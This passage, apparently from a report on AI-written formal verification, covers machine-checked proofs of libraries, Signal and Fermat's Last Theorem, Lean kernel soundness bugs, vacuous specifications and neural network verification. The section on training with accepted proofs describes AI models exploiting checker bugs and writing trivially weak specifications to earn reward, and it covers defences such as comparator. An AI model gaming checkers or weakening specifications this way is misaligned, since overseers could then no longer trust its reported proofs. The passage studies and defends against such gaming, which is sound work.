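The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have begun to do the same for x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder that is. To compare two strings, glibc on their processor uses a routine of 316 instructions with 45 jumps, while the musl routine on RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. Their first published theorem about a complete program covers every run from start to finish, but it doesn't rule out a crash while glibc is starting up. It also assumes that the program runs on the exact processor in their test machine and that Linux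 never refuses certain requests for memory.

Keles thinks that moving to compiled code solves only a small part of the problem. It removes the compiler from the trusted base, but the descriptions of the processor and of Linux remain, and somebody has to check that both are accurate.

### 239 theorems and hundreds of bugs

The project produced proofs for 239 entry points in a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their total length in its title, but Keles puts it at a billion lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. At that length, 239 proofs would total about 143 million lines, which is much closer to Smith's figure.

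That is about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction. The seL4 proof had about 27 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer for the amount of code they cover. They would fill about three million pages at roughly 57 lines per page, the figure implied by the seL4 estimate. Nobody will read these proofs, since only the checker needs to process them.

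OpenNET reports that while working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of a buffer. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. These libraries were already in Google's fuzzing programme, so the results are good evidence that proof can find errors that extensive testing misses.

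The total of 239 includes only successes, so it does not show how often Claude succeeds. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove. Where Claude first had to repair a library, the theorem applies to the repaired version, and people who still run the old one get no guarantee. A theorem also does not cover any part of a library that its test never calls.

### Signal's compiled code

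Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Even if its protocol is sound, an error in the code can expose messages. For example, the protocol requires a phone to delete each message's key after use, so that someone who later steals the phone's keys cannot decrypt messages intercepted earlier. A program that failed to delete the keys would still send and receive messages normally, so users would not notice the error.

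Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents called AlphaProof Code proved Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, in over three million lines of Lean. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives about 6.5 million lines for the same study. The two figures do not strictly conflict, but the lower one is safer to rely on because it comes from DeepMind's own announcement.

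The compiled program in the proof was a harness, a small program that uses Signal's library to set up sessions between two people and exchange messages. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the library or the app that displays the decrypted messages. It also assumes that the cryptography is perfect, meaning that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, which nobody has proved for any cipher in everyday use.

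Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents wrote the proofs in four weeks. Signal's staff commented on the method. According to Schock's *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* (2026), a German news report, people had to review only about 1 per cent of the codebase. If the codebase includes the proofs, 1 per cent is at least 30,000 lines, which is still a lot to read carefully. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026) accurately says that the code meets the security properties "the team specified". DeepMind has published the proofs and specifications, so outsiders can judge whether the team chose the right properties.

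Schock also reports that DeepMind tested the method by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the agents proved that the altered version was insecure. This is more informative than a failure to prove it secure, which could mean only that the agents had not found a proof. But the researchers who built the system ran the test themselves, and it covered only two known bugs.

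### What a proof costs now

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's then-new coding agent, Claude Code, could, surprisingly, complete many complex proof steps, although it still needed an expert as a "project manager". Later, in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents needed only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher to write the first complete machine-checked proof of the theorem.

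| Subject of the proof | AI system | Lines of proof | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 239 library test programs | Claude | About 180 million | A few weeks |
| Signal harness | AlphaProof Code | More than 3 million | Four weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 13 million | 11 days |

These are calendar times, so they are not directly comparable with the person-years spent on seL4. They also leave out the amount of computing used. The Fermat proof took about six billion output tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model produces. This is about 460 tokens for each line of the finished proof, far more than a line contains, so most of the output must have gone into planning and discarded attempts.

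The first attempts on Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the researchers moved them to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which others, so an agent could choose one piece to prove without understanding the whole. Dijkstra, by contrast, had thought a single mind must span every level of a program.

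Smaller projects now take less time too. In July 2025, engineers at Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, spent four person-weeks proving by hand that a design for transaction fees was sound. Category Labs estimates in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* that AI agents could now do more than 95 per cent of that proof and cut the time to less than a week. The company also says that agents still often take days over a proof, and can waste days trying to prove something false.

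### Bugs that models missed in review

The same report compares what AI models find when they review a design or program with what they find when they must reason about an exact property. Monad is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. It accepts transactions before it finishes executing earlier ones, so the balance it checks may be out of date. So that people can still pay their fees, it reserves 10 units of its currency, MON, in each account and cancels most transactions that would spend the reserve on anything else.

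The first written design checked only the account that sent the transaction. Suppose Alice has 10 MON and has authorised a program to act for her account. Bob sends a transaction that calls this program, which moves all of Alice's money elsewhere. The check passes because it examines only Bob's account. But Monad has already accepted Alice's next transaction, and she can no longer pay its fee, so the whole system halts.

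The engineers found this error while trying to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. In June 2026 they gave the flawed design to Claude Opus 4.8, which found a different bug but not this one. They tried something similar with three more bugs:

| Bug | Ordinary review by AI models | With a proof or an exact property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The design checks only the sender's account | Claude Opus 4.8 missed it | Engineers found it while writing a proof |
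| A change to the reserve takes effect at the wrong time | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it; GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 found it | Claude Opus 4.6 found it while attempting a proof, Gemini by reading an old one |
| The C++ code relies on a balance that may have changed | Claude Opus 4.8 missed it repeatedly | Claude Opus 4.8 found it when asked for a counterexample to a formal specification |
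| The C++ code reads past the end of one array into the next | Claude Opus 4.8 missed it, even with a hint | A proof about the code exposed it |

The last bug is easy to miss because the bytes are next to each other in memory. Category Labs gives a simpler program with the same kind of fault. The program has two adjacent groups of eight numbers and stores 123 at the start of the second group. It then writes nine zeros from the start of the first group, so the ninth zero replaces the 123. Anyone who pictures memory as a row of boxes would expect the program to return 0, but it returned 123 after the GCC compiler optimised it. C++ does not define what happens when a program goes past the end of a group, so the compiler could assume that the zeros never reached the second group.

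These trials support Dijkstra's view that exact reasoning exposes errors that a plausible reading conceals. But he would have been less pleased with how the models found the bugs. For the third bug, Claude had the formal specification and first produced a bogus proof sketch. It found the error only when the engineers asked for a counterexample, and looking for one is operational reasoning because it means searching for a particular run that violates the specification.

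The second bug is another example. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 designed its own version of the changeable reserve and proved it sound, developing the design and the proof together. Category Labs compares this to the method the computer scientist David Gries taught in a 1981 book, and it is also how Dijkstra wanted people to program. The model correctly noted that its design was stricter than the original, but did not mention that the original was faulty. When the engineers asked for a counterexample to the original, it found one on its first attempt. They now write the specification first, then ask the models for counterexamples, and attempt a proof only when they stop getting any.

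The trials are suggestive but weak evidence that proof beats review. Category Labs warns that its sample is too small for definite conclusions. It tested the models on bugs it already knew about, mostly from its own proof work, which favours proof. The questions also differed, since "Find a counterexample to this property" is much narrower than "review this code". A model might do just as well with the same property stated in plain English. Newer models found the second bug without any proof, though their training data may have included earlier discussions of it.

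Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a newer Claude model formalise one of Anthropic's own programs. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes, but Cherny's account does not compare the method with an ordinary review. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using AI models to find errors that do not make a program crash, and the simplest worked best, so a more elaborate method does not always find more. The bugs in the 123 libraries are the most convincing case because there were hundreds of them, but the comparison there is with fuzzing, not with review by an AI model.

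### Ordinary engineering, or a harder specification

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Cheap proofs would let people verify much more software, and the growing amount of AI-written code would give them a reason to. It would not matter if models "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker would reject it and the models would try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI model prove its code correct than have people review it.

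A year later Keles agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but does not find the words "formally verified" reassuring. Anyone can confirm a bug report by running the program on the reported input. A claim about every input is harder to confirm, because somebody has to examine the definitions, the model and the checker behind it. People used to trust that the specifications of seL4 and CompCert were not vacuous, because such work was slow, reviewers examined it closely and the researchers had reputations to protect. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, leaving far more than such reviewers can examine. He wants people to name the property they have proved instead of using the phrase.

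The two writers disagree less than this suggests, because Kleppmann also expected the difficulty to move to the specification. He thought writing a specification would still be much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and the Monad engineers' experience supports this. But a specification written quickly can still be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database that keeps its copies consistent by a method called Raft. Claude more or less reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with how etcd works. Across several leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real code. Claude had described etcd as if it were the familiar method it resembled, which is the mistake Dijkstra thought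 people make with computers.

Proof has come close to ordinary engineering for the 123 libraries because one simple requirement applies to all of them and existing tests supply the entry points. Most of what people want from software is less uniform. Keles explains this difficulty, which Dijkstra called the pleasantness problem, with the kind of analogy Dijkstra disliked. Keles compares a program to a car in which the database is the engine and the user interface is the seat, and no formula defines a comfortable seat.

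Monad's fee rule has the same difficulty even though it is deep inside the system. The engineers proved that every accepted transaction can pay its fee, but a system that took each fee and then cancelled the transaction would also meet that requirement. An internal review later found that Monad was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. Category Labs has since worked out the property that would have prevented this: Monad should cancel a transaction only if letting it through could stop a later transaction that Monad might accept from paying its fee.

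## Checked proofs that guaranteed less than they seemed to

Nobody can read the millions of lines of proof that AI models now write, so people must rely on the checker's verdict. In 2026 a tester crashed a proved compression library through code that its proofs did not cover. The same year, researchers found that most of the programs in a set of "verified" AI-written code had no postcondition to prove, and Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture.

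### A compression library and the code around it

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes how the compression library lean-zip began. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert the C library zlib into Lean with little human guidance. Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The last step, unfinished when de Moura wrote, was to write a faster version and prove that it gives the same results as the readable one.

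The main theorem guarantees that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data. De Moura explains that the size limit, which compression itself doesn't require, came from the way the AI built the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. In a later version of the theorem, shown in a Lean presentation, the user sets a maximum output size and the data only has to fit within it.

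The theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, although they would fail zlib's tests. The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip's compressor did not produce, such as those made by an attacker.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which Claude attacked lean-zip with files of that sort. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up if it knew the code was proved. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 more files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

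One of the two faults it found was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A ZIP file records the size of each item inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program makes this check first.

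The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes for a program that may write many more. This is the same mistake about addition as in binary search. The fault affected every version of Lean released until then. Proving the theorem could not have revealed the fault, because an array in Lean's logic is a mathematical object that takes up no memory.

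Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, while the C library has had such errors for decades. Much of this difference is probably due to Lean as a programming language rather than to the theorem, since the archive reader, which had no theorems, had no memory errors of its own either. The tools checked for crashes and memory errors, so the 106 million runs provide little evidence about whether data comes back unchanged.

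### The largest number in a list

lean-zip's theorem is at least about what the library is for. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, studied AI-written programs whose proofs often had nothing to do with the answer. They ask whether the verifier accepts a program, whether the program's postcondition refers to a separately written specification, and whether that specification captures what people wanted.

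Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose it always returns 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7. The specification defines a condition called MaxCorrect, and whether the verifier accepts the program depends on what that condition says and whether the program uses it:

| Postcondition | Refers to the specification? | Does the verifier accept the program? |
| --- | --- | --- |
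| None | No | Yes |
| MaxCorrect, defined as "the result is at least 0" | Yes | Yes |
| MaxCorrect, defined as "the result is in the list, and nothing in the list is larger" | Yes | No |
| The same full condition, written out without the name MaxCorrect | No | No |

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often this happens with a published method for generating verified programs. An AI model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and software translates it into Python. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten attempts at each of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1 per cent), but only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the specification.

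The last row of the table shows why the second figure needs care. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference does not by itself make a specification empty, because a program can state a good postcondition directly. More tellingly, 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. For those, Dafny had proved, for example, that the program finishes, but nothing about whether its answer is right. The programs came with examples of correct answers, but Dafny assumed these held during verification and left them to be tested when the program ran.

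Most of the programs worked anyway. Of all 1,640 attempts, 92.6 per cent passed the basic tests and 77.4 per cent passed a stricter set. So at least 355 of the programs that Dafny accepted failed the stricter tests. The example program in Claude's instructions had no postcondition either, and Claude may have copied it, so the missing postconditions are not evidence that Claude was trying to cheat. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" percentage, not the method.

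Their own system, VCG, rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. It still produced fully verified programs that failed hidden tests, 124 of 1,080 (11.48 per cent) on one set of problems and 229 of 1,545 (14.82 per cent) on another. Possible causes include specifications like the one in the second row of the table, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and errors in the tests themselves. The study does not determine how many failures each one caused.

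A more direct check is to run the postcondition on answers known to be right or wrong. If it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7, it is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues applied this check and others to 1,316 programs from the second set of problems that had passed their tests and been verified by VCG. Only 535 passed every check. The rest had a flawed specification or failed one of the other checks, which testing the program alone would not reveal.

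Another remedy, suggested by De Moura, is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For this task, that program could sort the list and return the last number. An AI model would then have to prove that its faster program returns the same number as the slow one for every list, which rules out a program that always returns 0.

AI models do not always weaken the requirement. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models 303 C functions with descriptions of their intended behaviour and asked them to add everything the verification tool VeriFast needed. The preconditions and postconditions kept the intended behaviour 92 per cent of the time, but VeriFast could verify only 31.4 per cent of the results. The usual failure was an unsuccessful proof, which nobody could mistake for a guarantee. The study used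 older models, so current ones would probably succeed more often.

### From one false theorem to all of them

A good specification does not protect against a soundness bug in the checker. Suppose a checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal. A program that divides 17 by 5 and returns 0, remainder 17, should fail the check because the remainder is not less than 5. But if 17 equals 0 and 5 equals 1, then "17 < 5" is equivalent to "0 < 1", which is true, so the checker would accept the program.

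The same thing happens outside arithmetic. Suppose a checker accepts both a statement P and its opposite, as it would if it accepted 0 = 1, because 0 ≠ 1 has an ordinary proof. For any other statement Q, "P or Q" follows from P. Since the checker also accepts that P is false, Q follows. Q can be any statement, including one about Signal or a nuclear reactor.

In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs in the kernel that allowed this. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had accepted certain definitions containing variables that had not been introduced, and according to Lean, it now guards against them. Lean (2026) explains in the notes for the corrected version that only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat.

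The second bug attracted more attention because somebody used it to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers' account that they had a fix ready within an hour.

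The fault was a missing check. Lean lets people define new types of data, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. When the kernel processed certain definitions of this kind, it dropped some parts without checking them. The repair makes it check those parts. An earlier stage of Lean also checks them, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug. The developers stress that the mistake was in the program, not in the logic it implements.

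A third case, reported in September, arose outside the kernel. Lean can prove some statements by running compiled code and trusting the result. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function for extracting part of a text whose compiled code behaved differently from its definition in Lean's logic. For some extreme requests, the logical definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole text. Together they implied that an empty text was not empty, and Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The developers fixed a related memory error within about three hours and made the two versions agree five days after the report.

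### Lists of axioms and second opinions

Lean can list every axiom, or statement assumed without proof, that a theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard. According to the Lean Language Reference, any other axiom indicates that the proof is incomplete or relies on an extra assumption, such as the result of running compiled code. The list for Trail of Bits' proof of Fermat's theorem included such an axiom, so anyone who looked would have had reason to doubt the proof. But the list doesn't reveal bugs in the kernel. NIST's *CVE-2026-72844*, the official US record of the second July bug, reports that the resulting proof of a contradiction depends on no axioms.

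Lean recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that might be dishonest, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person first states the theorem without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly, including every definition it uses, and that its proof depends only on permitted axioms. It processes the submission in isolation and exports the proof as plain data, so that any program hidden in the submission cannot interfere with the check.

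The two July bugs and the September mismatch call for different defences:

| Flaw | What protects against it |
| --- | --- |
| Kernel accepts variables that nothing introduced | Comparator |
| Kernel drops parts of a definition before checking them | An up-to-date independent checker |
| Compiled code disagrees with the logic | The list of axioms |

Comparator with Lean's own kernel did not protect against the second July bug. An independent checker, written separately from the kernel, might have, because a false proof would then have to get past two programs that probably have different bugs. But Kumar's proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, by using an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner,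 who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggests that AI models have simply become good enough to find such bugs.

Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied the kernel's treatment of these definitions. So a second checker adds little protection where it copies the first. In the notes on the fix, Lean (2026) promised to invest in more independent checkers. By December, comparator could use the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and two checkers that have their own correctness proofs. The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how many invalid ones they accept.

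Several checkers could still share a bug, and comparator or the isolation it relies on could fail. De Moura also argues that the same company should not supply both the AI model and the checker, because it would have a conflict of interest.

### Training on accepted proofs

Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI models to write proofs. A model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more common. If success means passing the checker, training also reinforces any trick the checker accepts, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard theorem, of which two are valid proofs and 20 exploit a bug in the checker. Then 20 of the 22 rewarded attempts reinforce the exploit. If the theorem is false, it has no valid proof, so every rewarded attempt reinforces the exploit.

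De Moura wrote in February that "a proof cannot be gamed", contrasting proofs with an AI-written compiler that contained fixed values chosen to pass its tests. That is true when the theorem is well chosen and the checker has no soundness bugs. By May, de Moura was warning in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut", and called the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety.

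In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Max, who has worked on formal methods for about eight years, bets $256 that within a year somebody will post a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean's extensions, bets against it. They agree that AI models will try to cheat and that Lean has more soundness bugs. Kumar's proof would not have won Max the bet, because people who reviewed it could see the trick. By Max's account, Kumar used the bug deliberately to publicise a company, so the proof is also not an example of a model cheating in training.

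Thomas mainly argues that a false proof is hard to hide from people who can inspect it in many ways. Comparator's exported data cannot run code, so investigators can safely examine it with as many tools as they like. A trick that gets past the kernel often fails elsewhere. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error. Max replies that security is never certain and that AI models are improving quickly. Thomas shares the worry about tricks buried in enormous proofs, and Claude's genuine proof of Fermat's Last Theorem already has 13 million lines.

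Even so, proof checkers are easier to harden than most other ways of grading AI work. An AI model can also learn to fool a person or another model that grades its essays, but nobody can define exactly which essays deserve a high grade. A checker that accepts a proof of 0 = 1 is plainly wrong, and its developers can find and add the missing check, then use the false proof to test every other checker. Each fix permanently blocks a trick for anyone who installs the new version.

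This advantage does not extend to specifications. If an AI model writes both the specification and the program, and developers reward it for accepted proofs, the specification "the result is at least 0" gets the same reward as a correct definition of the largest number and is easier to prove. Comparator avoids this only because someone trustworthy writes the theorem first. Thomas concedes that the case against Max's prediction covers little about mistakes in specifications, and both want people to be as suspicious of new definitions as of new axioms.

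## A neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions

Every program discussed so far consists of steps that a person or an AI model wrote down, and a proof can refer to each step. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on thousands of numbers that a training program set. The usual test case for proofs about neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft.

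ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes in all. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time left until the aircraft are at about the same height (nine values).

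### No line to attach an invariant to

A network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. This kind of unit is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. An ACAS Xu network has 300 of them in six layers, with about 13,000 weights and constants. Training gradually adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs are close to the right ones for a large set of examples.

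The code that runs a network is a short loop over the layers, with the invariant that after k passes the stored values are those of layer k. But the same loop and invariant would also work for a network that steers the drone into the intruder. The two networks differ in the 13,000 numbers, and no single number means "turn left". A proof about the advice therefore has to treat the network as one large formula.

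People can still write a specification for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are physical quantities. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of the prototype. One is that if the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the drone, the advice is never "clear of conflict". With the distance ρ in feet, the direction θ and heading ψ in radians, and the speeds v in feet per second, it reads:

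```
if    1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,
      v_own ≥ 980,  v_int ≥ 960
then  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

A heading of π, about 3.14, means the intruder is flying in exactly the opposite direction. The first two lines are a precondition and the last is a postcondition, as for the division program.

### Two units by hand

A network with one input x and two units is small enough to prove things about on paper:

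```
u := max(0, x − 1)
v := max(0, 2 − x)
y := u + v
```

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 3, and the claim is that y is always at least 1. Each unit has two cases, one in which it passes its sum on and one in which it outputs 0, which makes four combinations:

| Unit u | Unit v | Values of x | Output y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs 0 | Passes on 2 − x | 0 to 1 | 2 − x, which is at least 1 |
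| Passes on x − 1 | Passes on 2 − x | 1 to 2 | Exactly 1 |
| Passes on x − 1 | Outputs 0 | 2 to 3 | x − 1, which is at least 1 |
| Outputs 0 | Outputs 0 | None | Impossible, since x would have to be at most 1 and at least 2 |

That proves the claim for every x in the range. The same table refutes the claim that y never exceeds 1.5, because in the third row x = 3 gives y = 2.

Within each row the network is linear, so a standard procedure called the simplex method can find a counterexample or show that none exists. But with 300 units there are 2^300 rows, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to check one by one.

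Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues wrote, searches for a counterexample to the property without splitting most units into cases. At first it allows outputs that violate a unit's rule, such as an output of 0.5 for a sum of 0. It then repairs these units one at a time, using simplex steps to keep all the linear equations true. It splits a unit into its two cases, and searches each separately, only after repairing that unit five times. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

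Reluplex also works out the range of values each unit can have. If x in the small network is between 0 and 0.5, then x − 1 must be negative and 2 − x must be positive, so there is nothing to split. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

### What Reluplex found

These are five of the ten properties, with the total time for the networks on which Reluplex finished:

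| Property | Result in 2017 | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 4.6 days |
| For such an intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
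| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Unfinished for the 1 network tested | None |
| With a large vertical separation, after "weak left" the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The failure in the last row was a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. Testing in simulation had already found the same kind of disagreement as the attempt at proof, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had complained that people adjust specifications to match programs, and this is an example, though the fault may well have been in the property.

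The property about the approaching intruder also guarantees less than it seems to. At those speeds the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. A network could satisfy the property and still give its first warning too late to help. Katz and colleagues left open whether a drone that follows the advice avoids a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined this by following the advice and the aircraft's movements together over time, and found the networks unsafe. In one encounter, the networks keep advising a weak right turn for eight seconds while the distance falls from 4,208 to 2,532 feet, and only then advise a strong one.

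### The same answer nearby

Nobody can write a precondition like the one above for the many networks that classify pictures or sentences. A picture is a long list of pixel values, and no known formula picks out the lists that show a pedestrian. If there were one, engineers would have little need to train a network. So there is no specification for "recognises a pedestrian" that anyone could prove a network meets.

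Researchers mostly prove local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an input x₀, for a margin ε, if changing each number in x₀ by at most ε never changes the network's answer. Suppose the two-unit network advises a turn whenever y is more than 1.2. It advises no turn at x₀ = 1.5 or at any other x from 0.8 to 2.2, so it is robust at x₀ for ε = 0.7. It is not robust there for ε = 0.8, because x = 0.7 gives y = 1.3 and the network advises a turn.

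A larger margin lets more units switch between their two cases, which makes the proof harder. At one input of an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex proved robustness for ε = 0.01 in six seconds but took four hours for ε = 0.1. At another input, it found a change of no more than 0.05 that altered the network's advice.

Local robustness requires a network to give the same answer at an input x₀ and at all similar inputs, whether or not that answer is right. A network that classifies a picture of a pedestrian as a lamppost, and does the same for every similar picture, is perfectly robust at that picture. A network that gives one answer to every input is robust everywhere. On its own, the property is therefore close to a vacuous specification, and it becomes useful only when a person has confirmed that the answer at x₀ is right. Even then, it covers small changes in brightness but doesn't cover the same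 pedestrian seen from the other side of the road.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test problems used in a yearly competition for network verifiers. Some of these problems use other substitutes for a definition. In one set, a network estimates the distance to a vehicle in a camera image. A second network is given a distance and generates the image, and the property to prove is that the estimate is close to that distance. A proof covers only images the generator can make. In another set, a classifier answers questions such as whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A proof that the classifier is right everywhere in the box doesn't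 cover a rewording that falls outside it.

### Rounding

A computer stores most fractions with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Verifiers usually treat arithmetic as exact, which is another form of the mistake about addition that broke binary search.

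Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack verified networks. They trained two networks to resist small changes to their input, one on handwritten digits and one on small photographs. Starting with a picture for which a verifier had confirmed robustness, they dimmed it until the verifier could only just confirm it. Next they used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the network's answer. Then they changed the pixels at random by less than a millionth until rounding errors changed the answer.

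Jia and Rinard tried 32 pictures for each network and five ways of doing the same calculation on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a picture that the verifier had ruled out. The fastest method, which rounds least accurately, failed on 25 of the 32 pictures, and another failed on only 6. These failures show that the "proved" statement was false for the program that people would run. They don't show how often this would happen with ordinary pictures, because Jia and Rinard chose borderline ones on purpose.

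An obvious remedy is to prove robustness for ε = 0.1 and claim it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this, because nobody has shown that the error is smaller than the gap, and an attacker who can design the network can make the error as large as they like. They discuss three better repairs:

| Repair | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Do all the arithmetic exactly, in the verifier and the network | Probably very slow, and no common software runs networks exactly |
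| Keep a lower and an upper bound for every value, always rounding outwards | Valid only for a particular way of calculating, which the proof has to name |
| Restrict weights and values to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding removes every error | Few people had studied how to train such networks well |

The second repair is the most practical, but it needs an accurate description of how the network will run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic used to run them and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested, including ones that handle rounding correctly in theory.

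### How far the methods reach now

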